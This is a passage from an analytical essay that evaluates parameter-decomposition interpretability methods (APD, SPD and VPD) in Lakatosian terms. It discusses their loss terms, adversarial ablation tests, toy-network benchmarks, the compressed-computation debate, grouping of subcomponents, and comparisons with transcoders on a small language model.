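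In place of gradients and top-k, SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number from 0 to 1. SPD then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c .$$

The mask always lies between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays as it is, one with importance 0 can end up at any strength, and one with importance 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength. The masked matrix is $W'(r)=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top$, and the condition SPD tries to meet is

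$$f\big(x\,|\,W'(r)\big)\approx f(x\,|\,W)\quad\text{for every possible } r.$$

SPD can't check every value of $r$ because there are infinitely many, so it checks randomly sampled ones. One sample per training step turned out to be enough. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the procedure to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall.

The loss has four terms. One makes the subcomponents add up to $W$. Two measure how much random masks change the network's output, one by masking all matrices at once and the other by masking one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The fourth, $\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p$, pushes the importances down. Without it, SPD could give every subcomponent an importance of 1, which would keep every mask at 1 and leave the output unchanged.

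This removes APD's four problems fairly directly. The pieces are small, nobody has to choose $k$, and SPD measures the effect of an ablation by performing it. Shrinkage goes away because the penalty applies to the importances, not to the sizes of the pieces. If an importance comes out at 0.95 when it should be 1, a mask can weaken the subcomponent by at most 5%. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that top-k gave no training signal to the components it left out, so a component that APD had wrongly dropped could not recover on that input. In SPD, a subcomponent wrongly judged unimportant is usually still partly on, so training can correct the mistake.

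Braun and colleagues had already planned much of this. They had listed lower-rank components and masks learned separately for each input as next steps, and they had found in a toy network that restricting components to rank one nearly removed the problem with $k$. SPD was therefore not ad hoc in Zahar's sense of departing from the program's own way of developing its theories. In this respect it resembles Bohr's revision of his atomic model to let the nucleus move.

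Some of SPD's changes also made new claims, and others did not. Using rank-one pieces reduced the computation needed but narrowed the claim. An APD component could span several layers, and finding such mechanisms was one of the attractions of working in weight space. With SPD, researchers have to assemble them afterward by grouping subcomponents that matter on the same inputs. In the toy networks the right groups were obvious. VPD has a grouping procedure, but its developers did not tune it carefully and rarely used the groups.

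Causal importance added a falsifiable claim about the original network. An attribution of 0.3 is only a score for ranking components, whereas an importance of 0.3 on a given input implies that cutting the subcomponent to 30% of its strength, along with any permitted cuts to the other subcomponents, leaves the output nearly unchanged.

But SPD is trained to make such claims true. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues removed random halves of the components from toy networks and found that the output mostly survived as long as they kept the components in use. This was a real test because APD's loss didn't reward it. In the acknowledgments of the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues thank Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, for suggesting that they train on an early version of the random-mask loss, which they had until then used only to check their results. This change may have done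 more for the method than anything else in SPD, but it also turned one of the program's few independent tests into a training objective, so surviving random ablations has counted as accommodation since then.

### Two subcomponents that cancel

Suppose that on some input, subcomponent A adds 1 to a token's score and subcomponent B subtracts 1. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the score differs from the original by

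$$m_A-m_B .$$

If we remove both, the difference is 0 − 0, so the score doesn't change. If we remove only A, the score falls by 1, and if we remove only B, it rises by 1. Setting both importances to 0 would therefore pass a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together. The stricter test allows every mask between $g$ and 1, so with both importances at 0 it includes the case $m_A=1$, $m_B=0$, and the decomposition fails the test. Raising only A's importance to 1 isn't enough, because $m_B$ can still be 0. The score stays the same under every permitted mask only if both importances are 1.

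It seems right to count components A and B as important even when their contributions cancel. If we called both unimportant and somebody later deleted B, nothing would cancel A's contribution, and the deletion would have an effect that our explanation had ruled out. Braun and colleagues gave a more drastic example in their 2025 appendix. It starts with a large set of expert networks, each good at one task and none related to the network under study. Their sum differs from the real weights, but dividing the difference equally among them makes them add up to the network exactly. Using one adjusted expert at a time is then enough to reproduce the network's behavior, although the experts reveal nothing about how it works. Partial and mixed ablations would expose this decomposition as false.

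Random masks do apply this stricter test, but weakly. Let both subcomponents have the same importance $g$, measure damage as the squared change in the score, and charge a penalty of $\lambda g$ for each. (VPD's actual penalty has a different shape.) The average damage from random masks is $(1-g)^2/6$, while the worst permitted masks do damage of $(1-g)^2$. Training therefore minimizes one of

$$\tfrac16(1-g)^2+2\lambda g\qquad\text{or}\qquad(1-g)^2+2\lambda g .$$

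With $\lambda=0.1$, the best $g$ is 0.9 under the worst masks and 0.4 under random ones. With $\lambda=0.2$, it is 0.8 under the worst masks and 0 under random ones, where both subcomponents therefore count as completely unimportant.

The gap widens with more subcomponents. Suppose 50 subcomponents judged unimportant each add 0.1 to the score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.3. Keeping the first 50 and removing the rest changes it by 5, but random sampling will almost never produce that combination.

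VPD applies the test to subcomponents, not to whole components. If A and B are two pieces of one mechanism, the mechanism as a whole contributes nothing on this input and we can remove it safely, but VPD would still mark both pieces as important. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their test is somewhat stricter than the one for whole components and don't know whether this causes much trouble. If it does, the count of 205 subcomponents needed per token is an overestimate.

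### VPD: an adversary and four other losses

SPD worked on toy networks, but when its inventors tried it on language models they found that they had "under-appreciated the importance of reconstruction under worst-case ablation masking". VPD adds a search for the worst masks, a penalty on subcomponents that matter too often, and an explicit remainder $\Delta=W-\sum_cu_cv_c^\top$ for every matrix. Its loss is

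$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens in a batch, $N$ is the number of weights, and $s_c$ is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over the batch. This sum is roughly the number of tokens on which subcomponent $c$ matters.

| Term | Formula | Weight $\beta$ |
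| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage from the worst masks found | $\max_r D\big(f(x\mid W),f(x\mid W'(r))\big)$ | 0.5 |
| Damage from random masks | the same $D$, with random $r$ | 0.5 |
| Importance | $\frac1n\sum_c s_c$ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | $\frac1n\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ | 0.0001 |
| Size of the remainder | $\frac1N\sum\Delta_{ij}^2$ | 10,000,000 |

The loss weights in effect set a threshold for calling a subcomponent unimportant. For a subcomponent that matters on 1% of tokens, marking it as important on one more token adds about 0.001 to the loss. Training will therefore tend to mark it as unimportant on any token where leaving it out raises the KL divergence by less than that. So an importance of 0 means that a subcomponent makes too little difference to be worth listing, and different loss weights would have given a figure other than 205.

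To find damaging masks, VPD starts with a set of values for $r$, computes how a slight change in each would affect the damage, moves them all in the direction that increases it, and clips them to between 0 and 1. Starting this search from scratch at every training step would take a lot of compute, so VPD keeps the values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. There is one value for each subcomponent at each position in the batch, about 1.3 billion in all. Because new text arrives at every step, the values can't become tuned to a single passage. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search and run it for longer, since training might have produced a decomposition that keeps the long-running search stuck on masks that do little damage.

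This revision added more testable content than any other. On a typical token, VPD marks all but 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use as unimportant. This now implies that no permitted combination of ablations to the unimportant subcomponents will do much harm, so a single damaging combination would refute it. Several earlier methods find a subnetwork responsible for some behavior by learning which parts they can switch off, without testing partial ablations. VPD's inventors consider it very unlikely that those subnetworks would withstand adversarial ablation. Anyone with one of the older subnetworks can test this prediction, and VPD's loss does not optimize for it to be true. In the post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues add that adversarial ablation had seemed important for finding the right nodes in their own attribution graphs.

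Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD with only the adversary removed. Full VPD predicted text much better than this version when they removed the unimportant subcomponents almost completely. This confirms that the adversary works as intended, but the test is close to what the loss rewards. The result also counts a little against random masks. Researchers remove everything unimportant at once when they explain an output by the important subcomponents alone, and thousands of independent random masks will practically never all be close to zero together.

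The frequency penalty deals with merged mechanisms. Restricting subcomponents to rank one does not guarantee that each does only one thing. If two unrelated circuits write along the same direction $u$, then

$$u\,v_1^\top+u\,v_2^\top=u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top,$$

which is again a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits in groups of eight, where each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix, so a method that only counts important pieces would have no reason to separate the eight.

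The penalty favors separating circuits that matter on different tokens. Suppose two circuits each matter on eight tokens, with no tokens in common. Merging them would give one subcomponent that matters on 16 tokens instead of two that matter on eight each. The importance term is 16 either way (before dividing by $n$), but the frequency term is $16\log_2 17\approx65$ if they are merged and $2\times8\log_2 9\approx51$ if they are separate. If both circuits mattered on the same eight tokens, merging them would lower both terms. A commenter on the LessWrong post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD noted the related problem that the method would have trouble separating circuits that a model uses on every token.

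This revision mostly removed a difficulty. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Sharkey noticed that subcomponents were responding to two unrelated things, and this helped to motivate the penalty. The researchers were looking at what subcomponents respond to while they revised the method, and they changed the loss to get subcomponents with a single role. VPD has no loss term for being readable to people, but finding that its subcomponents each have one recognizable meaning is less use-novel than it would have been if its designers had never looked at what subcomponents respond to.

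SPD's subcomponents add up only approximately to the weights, and its masked network leaves out the difference. VPD fixes this by including the difference as a remainder $\Delta$. The remainder has importance fixed at 0 and its own mask, which the adversary can set. This revision made the sum constraint testable, although VPD's loss trains the decomposition to pass the test.

VPD also replaced SPD's small importance networks with one large transformer. Each small network received only a measure of how strongly its own subcomponent was reading the current input, so it could not account for another subcomponent cancelling the effect two layers later. The transformer receives the activations at all layers and tokens, including later tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues had suspected in the SPD paper that information from later layers might be necessary, so this change was also part of the plan. Other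 changes were purely technical. For instance, the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes learning easier at first and later forces the importances toward 0 or 1. Another change stops masks from going slightly negative, a fault that had distorted one of the figures in the SPD paper.

Two of APD's problems, sensitivity to settings and heavy computation, have partly returned. SPD's inventors had said that the weight on the importance term needed much less careful tuning than $k$, but their instructions for VPD call it "typically one of the most sensitive hyperparameters". If it is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents matter at once. The instructions list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, three of them extensively. Decomposing the 67M model took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to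 train it, and each step required several runs of the model along with an importance network much larger than the model itself. Cao and colleagues, who propose an alternative, report that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. Vigouroux and Sharkey keep both kinds of mask in tPD, and each of their training steps runs one batch of the chosen inputs and one batch of other data.

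### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues call the damage from adversarial masks the most important measure of a decomposition's quality. They tested theirs on a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens each, giving the search more and more steps to find harmful masks:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
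| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks in a random selection of the matrices give a KL divergence of 0.24, and a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of about 8. Although only the parts that the decomposition classifies as unimportant are changed, the model is noticeably damaged after 20 steps, but it still writes text that makes some sense. After 160 steps it is far worse than the model that gives every token the same probability, because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

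The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, and suspect that a much better result is possible. But they do not want complete robustness, because an unlimited adversary can exploit noise from idle circuits, causing valid decompositions to be rejected. The 100 subcomponents that each contribute 0.1 or −0.1 could be noise of this kind. If the same 50 are positive on most inputs, removing the other 50 exposes a real flaw, but if the signs vary randomly between inputs, the harmful combination is specific to a single input and unlikely to be found by accident. In a footnote, the researchers concede that idle circuits are still slightly involved, so a description that omits them is only "*mostly* mechanistically faithful".

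In the evaluation, the adversary must use the same masks on all the passages in a batch, so that the search can't exploit such noise. This restriction is sensible, but it weakens the argument that chance effects explain the figures in the table, because the adversary that reached a KL divergence of 40.2 was already working under it. One set of masks ruined the model's predictions across 65,536 tokens of text. The adversary may still have fitted its masks to this particular batch, since it had tens of thousands of values to adjust. Applying the same masks to fresh text would show whether it did. The decomposition would have a systematic flaw if the KL divergence stayed near 40, but the argument about chance effects would be much stronger if it fell to something like 0.3.

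The number of search steps is a poor basis for deciding whether a decomposition fails this standard, because the number needed depends on how good the search is. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search "relatively primitive", and a better one might do in 20 steps what now takes 320. They would rather judge a decomposition by the ablations that people would realistically perform, such as erasing some of a model's knowledge of biology by ablating subcomponents that matter only in biological text. The model's behavior on other subjects should then stay the same. A decomposition could fail that test, provided somebody says beforehand which subjects they will erase and how large a KL divergence they will accept elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues set no such limit, so for now a score of 40.2 counts as room for improvement and not as a refutation. Comparing two versions of the method requires no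 threshold, so the run without the adversary is still informative.

A limit on the KL divergence alone would not be enough either, because a decomposition can become more robust by marking more subcomponents as important. If nearly all of them have importance 1, the adversary can ablate almost nothing. A usable standard would have to limit both, for instance to 250 important subcomponents per token and a KL divergence of 0.5 on fresh text.

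Even then, the whole network taken as a single component would pass. To exclude it, we must require components to be simple, and there is no principled measure of simplicity. APD used rank, but Braun and colleagues warned in 2025 that the same computation can have a higher rank when a network spreads it over two layers than when it fits into one. SPD and VPD confine every subcomponent to a single matrix, which leaves that bias in place. The merged circuits show that rank can also understate complexity, since one rank-one matrix can contain eight of them. The frequency penalty corrects this error, and Bushnaq and colleagues say there may be others they have not yet identified.

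## Tests on networks whose mechanisms are known

Researchers can decompose a network whose mechanisms they already know and compare the result with those mechanisms, which avoids having to settle how much robustness is enough. Braun and colleagues tested APD this way on small trained networks in January 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the tests with SPD in June and added harder ones. Such a test is only as good as the researchers' knowledge of the mechanisms, which they must have without relying on the method.

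### Three toy models

The simplest network is Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which compresses sparse inputs and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

With five inputs and two dimensions, $W$ has five columns, one for each input. If only the third input is present, the network needs only the third column. The expected answer is therefore five pieces, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorizations can't return this answer because $W$ has rank two, so they find at most two pieces.

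The toy model of compressed computation has 100 inputs and must output $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. A layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds to it, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the sum to 100 outputs. If each neuron computed one ReLU, the network could compute the function for only half of the inputs. The trained network did better, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons, so Braun and colleagues expected 100 components, one per function. The cross-layer model has the same task, but its neurons and the mechanism for each function are spread over several layers.

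| Network | Size | APD | SPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superposition | 5 inputs in 2 dimensions; 40 in 10 | right directions, pieces 11% and 7% too small | right directions, sizes within 1% |
| Superposition with an identity matrix | the same, plus a 2 × 2 or 10 × 10 matrix | failed | 7 and 50 pieces, as expected |
| Compressed computation | 100 inputs, 50 neurons | 100 components, some partly serving a second function | 100 pieces for the input matrix, one block of rank 50 for the output matrix |
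| Cross-layer, two layers | 100 inputs, 25 neurons per layer | 100 components, more of them serving two functions | as above, but spread over both layers |
| Cross-layer, three layers | 102 inputs, 17 neurons per layer | struggled | 102 pieces per input matrix and one block of rank 51 |

SPD did clearly better than APD, which had been very brittle even on the network with five inputs and worked there only after a special adjustment. However, SPD's results on the cross-layer models depended on the random start. In the two-layer model its pieces were also slightly too strong, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand.

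These results go somewhat beyond the training objective, because the loss doesn't contain the expected pieces. But the researchers knew what they were looking for while they adjusted the settings, and they ran all the tests themselves. The rival program can also account for the first network, since a good dictionary for its two-dimensional vectors would contain the same five directions.

The network with the identity matrix is a better test, because an identity matrix copies a vector unchanged, and the two programs imply different numbers of parts for a copying step. Braun and colleagues had published a prediction in January that parameter decomposition would not split features. This came true when SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for the 2 × 2 identity matrix.

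The result is still a modest success. Bushnaq and colleagues derived the expected result from SPD's loss, since surplus pieces would keep the sum from matching the weights. The experiment therefore tested whether training reaches the solution that the loss favors, and APD's failure shows that this isn't guaranteed. Bushnaq and colleagues also argued that a transcoder would keep splitting the copying step, but they did not measure this.

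### An answer that changed

In the compressed-computation model, the output matrix carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD split this matrix into about 100 components, one per function, and Braun and colleagues counted this as recovering the true mechanisms. SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of them active even when only one input was present, so Bushnaq and colleagues treated them as a single mechanism of rank 50. They acknowledged that they had originally been unsure which answer was right, but concluded that SPD's was and attributed APD's result to a poor choice of $k$.

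Their reasons were that SPD's pieces reproduced the network's computations more cleanly and that none of them partly served a second function. But the right answer for this matrix now came from SPD, so it could no longer be used to test SPD. And if SPD is right, the decomposition that passed the January experiment was wrong.

SPD's result also depends on a setting, the weight on the importance term. With too much weight, the output matrix splits into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as it did under APD. With too little, several subcomponents of the input matrix matter for the same input. Knowing the right number of pieces helped in choosing the weight, as it had in choosing $k$ for APD. Too much weight also pushed the importances far below 1 and made the reconstruction worse, which gave Bushnaq and colleagues one other clue. This clue would also be available in a language model.

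### Does the network compute 100 functions?

In computation in superposition, a network relies on sparse inputs to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected in January that their model might not be an example of this, so they gave it a different name. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the suspicion was right, and first did so in a LessWrong post of the same title in June 2025.

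The problem is in the residual stream, which should carry $x$ to the outputs unchanged. The 100 random directions that represent the inputs are only nearly perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. The outputs receive $x-Mx$ instead of $x$, where $M$ is a matrix of small numbers, typically around 0.03. To correct this, the neurons have to produce

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx .$$

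The extra term makes the task easier, as a simplified calculation shows. When a single positive input is present, the neurons have to approximate the matrix $I+M$, where $I$ is the identity, and 50 neurons can cover at most 50 of its 100 directions. Without $M$, all directions have size 1, so ignoring any 50 gives a squared error of 50. Suppose $M$ enlarges half of the directions to 1.3 and shrinks the others to 0.7. Ignoring the small ones then gives an error of only 50 × 0.7² = 24.5. Leaving the leak from negative inputs uncorrected adds 100 × 0.3² = 9. The total is 33.5, a third less than without $M$, even though the neurons still cover only 50 directions.

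The trained network had a loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.083 for a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they removed $M$ and grew with the size of $M$ up to a point. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that $M$ enlarges most.

Braun and colleagues hypothesized that the residual stream only helped training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with $M$ and then continued training without it. The loss immediately returned to the level of the simple solution, so the hypothesis was wrong. But they have not fully explained the network, because a solution they constructed from $M$ alone beats the simple solution but not the trained one.

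This removes the main reason to be impressed by the original result. APD and SPD may still have decomposed the network correctly, but the network isn't an example of 50 neurons computing 100 functions, so decomposing it doesn't show that the methods can separate such computations.

The answer of 100 pieces for the input matrix was also too easy to get. There are 100 input directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so we can choose 100 reading directions that each respond to one input and ignore the other 99. With these, we can describe what any input matrix, even a random one, does to the inputs as 100 rank-one pieces, and each input needs only one of them. Finding 100 pieces therefore shows that the network reads all of its inputs, but not what it computes from them. Running SPD on a network with a random input matrix would have been a useful control.

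Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, supervised this work while at Apollo Research, so the correction came partly from inside the program. Bushnaq and colleagues cited the post in a footnote of the SPD paper but still listed the model among those with known mechanisms.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the test in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* by removing the residual connection and training the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. In their post about the result, they credit a comment by Bushnaq for the idea of changing the loss. The new loss favors handling all 100 functions moderately well. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half of its outputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.7 on all of them. The mean squared errors are almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.49, but the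 mean fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.24.

The resulting network appears to compute in superposition. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which the researchers call a codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input's codeword of the same length, the network's largest output switched to the one for the other input every time. Given the list of codewords, a description with three adjustable numbers comes within 13% of the trained network's loss. A network that ignores half of the inputs has a loss about 28 times as high.

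Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked this out without parameter decomposition and plan to test APD and SPD on the network. That would be a much fairer test than the original. The input matrix will probably again split into 100 pieces almost automatically, so it would help if someone said beforehand what should happen to the output matrix.

### A copying circuit and two athletes

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) tests parameter decomposition on a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. Interpretability researchers had already described this network's mechanism without using parameter decomposition. The network reads 64 tokens, in which a special marker appears once at a random position and again at the end, and has to predict the token that followed the first marker.

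The known solution is an induction circuit, which has two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to the marker and picks up the information that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. SPD needed only one subcomponent in each of five matrices, and these were mostly active at the expected positions. To check the first step, Christensen and Smith removed the position information from the token that should attend to the marker. Its attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

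The sixth matrix, which copies the token's identity, needed 11 subcomponents, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith explain that one dimension isn't enough to tell 128 possible tokens apart. This is plausible, but they don't say they predicted it. Attention in the first layer also differed from the original network's, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The difference may be harmless, since only the final prediction counted in training, but the decomposition still reproduced the output better than the steps leading to it.

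Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. These sentences leave most of the weights unused, so training could build a new mechanism from the unused parts that got both answers right, while all the pieces still added up to the original weights. They prevented this with a loss that replaces only a random selection of layers at a time. The sum constraint therefore guarantees little when the data are narrow.

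The revised method found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these subcomponents' directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on a set of 100 other facts. The model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf. Neither the other facts nor this reversed prompt was part of the training objective, so these are real tests, although Christensen and Smith report no prior prediction. Someone using dictionary learning would also expect to disrupt a fact about an athlete, so the result doesn't favor one program over the other.

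They suggest they may have found where GPT-2 stores the two facts. But in the same paper they delete the entire MLP layer where editing the Bryant fact works best, and the model still answers correctly, so an edit can succeed where the fact isn't stored. They can't run this check on the first MLP because deleting it wrecks the model.

Both researchers list themselves as independent, which makes this one of the program's few outside tests, but they contributed to SPD's development and often discussed it with its inventors. Smith had also co-written one of the founding papers on sparse autoencoders with Sharkey.

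### How should we group the pieces?

The usual rule for assembling subcomponents into mechanisms is coactivation, which groups subcomponents that matter on the same inputs. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested a proposed replacement based on Fisher geometry. This rule uses gradients to group subcomponents that affect the output in similar ways.

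Mayner registered a prediction that Fisher geometry would recover the known groups better than coactivation would. The test used 20 published decompositions of networks like the compressed-computation and cross-layer models, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. Mayner scored agreement with the known groups on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Coactivation scored 0.99 and Fisher geometry scored −0.01, no better than a shuffled control. A third rule, K-FAC, which takes more account of the weights, scored 0.25.

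The failed prediction is convincing as one made in advance, because there is no reason to backdate a prediction that turned out wrong. Coactivation's near-perfect score is less impressive. In the networks with several layers, the known groups consist of subcomponents that serve the same input. Those subcomponents matter at the same times, so coactivation was almost certain to group them together. Fisher geometry also had a fair chance, though, because each function has its own output.

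The registered plan mattered most in a second experiment, on 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups. Fisher geometry scored 0.36 and coactivation scored zero, but Mayner did not count this as a win for the original idea over a working baseline. Mayner had decided beforehand that coactivation would count as a working baseline only if it scored at least 0.60 at telling pairs from the same group apart from other pairs, where guessing scores 0.50, and it scored 0.47.

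The plan also included the 67M model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD. The plan required training and test passages to come from different documents, but the dataset doesn't record which document each passage came from, so there was no verdict on this model. Mayner then wrote an amended protocol that split the data by passage instead, and finalized it before computing any test results. The main comparison was now between coactivation and two other gradient-based rules, one of them K-FAC, with Fisher geometry as a control.

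Coactivation again produced the best groups, which could compress the model with less damage to its predictions than those of any other rule that gave a valid result. In a prompt where the model had to close a round bracket, removing the coactivation groups lowered the log-probability of the bracket by 18.3, compared with 4.7 and 5.7 for the two main alternatives. In another, where the model had to continue a sentence about a businesswoman with "her", switching on only the coactivation groups restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability, while the other rules' groups restored almost nothing.

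However, removing the coactivation groups also did more damage to the model's performance on unrelated text, so some of their larger effect on the target may come from removing parts that the model uses for many purposes. Coactivation had another advantage because it relies on causal importances, which VPD trains to predict what can be removed safely, and the compression test measures something similar. Neither experiment compares parameter decomposition with activation dictionaries, so the results don't count for or against the rival program.

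Goodfire hosts Mayner's report under its own name, but the report doesn't state Mayner's affiliation. Mayner could be an employee or a customer, since Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes a platform for customers with an agent that plans and runs experiments. Without a stated relationship, we shouldn't count the test as an independent check.

In Lakatos's terms, the test refuted a proposed change to the protective belt. Researchers group the pieces after the decomposition, and the assumptions in the hard core could all be true whether Fisher geometry or coactivation is better at finding which pieces belong together. Supporters could therefore keep using coactivation without giving up any of those assumptions.

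## Tests on a language model against activation dictionaries

Nobody knows a language model's mechanisms in advance, so researchers can't check a decomposition against a known answer, as they can for a toy network. Bushnaq and colleagues instead compared VPD's decomposition of the 67M model with transcoders trained on the same model. They also ablated parts of the model to see whether it behaved as the decomposition implied. Four of their claims bear on the contest between the two programs: VPD does not split features, it describes the model more economically than transcoders do, it can decompose attention that involves several heads, and it shows that small circuits can mislead. VPD's inventors chose and ran all of these tests themselves.

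### How much of the model the parts reproduce

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and left about three quarters of them idle. Of the 9,972 in use, 3,709 are in the first layer, 848 in the second, 1,943 in the third and 3,472 in the fourth. A token needs 205 subcomponents on average, or between eight and nine per weight matrix, while each matrix has a rank of up to 768.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure how much of the model these parts reproduce with a metric called pretraining compute recovered. They find the point in the original model's training when its cross-entropy matched the decomposed model's, and report the share of the training compute used by then.

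| What stays in the model | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The percentages look worse than the losses because the model trained on 52 billion tokens, almost 800 per parameter, and toward the end a lot of compute produced very little improvement. A rise of 0.01 in cross-entropy therefore lowers the percentage by 18 points. With only the important subcomponents left, the model's loss is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 19, instead of 1 in 15.

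Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% for GPT-4, whose large dictionary replaced only a single layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency, which is doubtful for a small model trained this long. In any case, VPD's training rewards accuracy under masks, so the table shows that the training worked but gives little evidence about whether the parts are mechanisms.

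### Does VPD split features?

The claim about feature splitting has been public the longest. Braun and colleagues made it in January 2025, arguing that surplus components would keep the sum of the components from matching the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues confirmed it on toy networks that June.

The VPD paper shows a gap in this argument with a decomposition that sums exactly to the original weights but can still split without limit. For each input $x$, an invented component $\theta_x$ reproduces the network's output on $x$ by itself and is declared important only on $x$. One more component, declared important on no input, equals the original weights minus all the invented components. Each input then needs only one component, but the result is a lookup table of the training data, which someone could build without looking inside the network.

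The requirement that unused components be harmless in any combination rules this out. Suppose the network has a single weight of 5 and the table has 100 entries. Each entry is 5, so the balancing component has to be 5 − 500 = −495. Keeping only the entry for the current input gives the correct weight of 5, but deleting only the balancing component gives 500. Random masks would produce errors of this kind almost immediately.

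So the prediction no longer rests on its first justification. It still counts as a prediction because it was public 16 months before the result on the language model. But the new justification relies on unused subcomponents being harmless, which VPD trains for. If that training succeeds, a lookup table is impossible, so the only open question is whether it succeeds.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the capacity of the main decomposition, about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. Every run used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, at about the same sparsity and accuracy. This is fewer than 9,972, possibly because the count covers only the MLPs. Transcoders with roughly 4,000 and 32,000 entries used nearly all of them.

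The loss doesn't guarantee the flat count, because VPD's frequency penalty rewards breaking a frequently used subcomponent into rarer ones. Although the count doesn't depend on capacity, it still depends on how high researchers set this penalty. The team warns in its instructions for decomposing new models that setting it too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

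A further test is less convincing. The team looked for parts of a small decomposition that had more than one counterpart in a large one, counting two parts as counterparts if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. This was true of 57.0% of the entries in the small transcoder and only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. However, when the team trained VPD repeatedly at the same capacity, a subcomponent's closest match in another run had an average similarity of only 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore probably have no counterpart above 0.5, let alone two. The 2.7% figure could be low because parts stayed whole or because the other run never found them. Counting only parts with at least one counterpart would have been more informative.

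The transcoders in this test also had a different training objective, since each learned to reproduce its own layer's output, while VPD learned to preserve the model's final output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), dictionaries trained on the final output almost always had directions closer to perpendicular to one another than locally trained ones did, which suggests less splitting. Some of the gap between 57.0% and 2.7% may therefore come from the objective rather than from the use of weights. The VPD team could have checked this with little extra work, because it had trained transcoders of both sizes on the final output for another comparison.

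There was also an apparent counterexample. When Bushnaq and colleagues put too much weight on SPD's importance term, the output matrix of the compressed-computation network broke up into about one subcomponent per input. This looked a lot like splitting, though the prediction did not quite cover it because they had not raised the capacity.

The VPD paper traces the problem to a mathematical bug. SPD's importance function kept a slight slope below zero, so some masks came out negative. A negative mask adds the opposite of a subcomponent instead of removing it, which no ablation should do. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept the masks from going below zero, the splitting largely disappeared. Blaming the procedure is the standard way to protect a hard core, but this explanation had a testable consequence, which the fix confirmed. However, they report this result in one sentence and don't publish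 the corrected figure.

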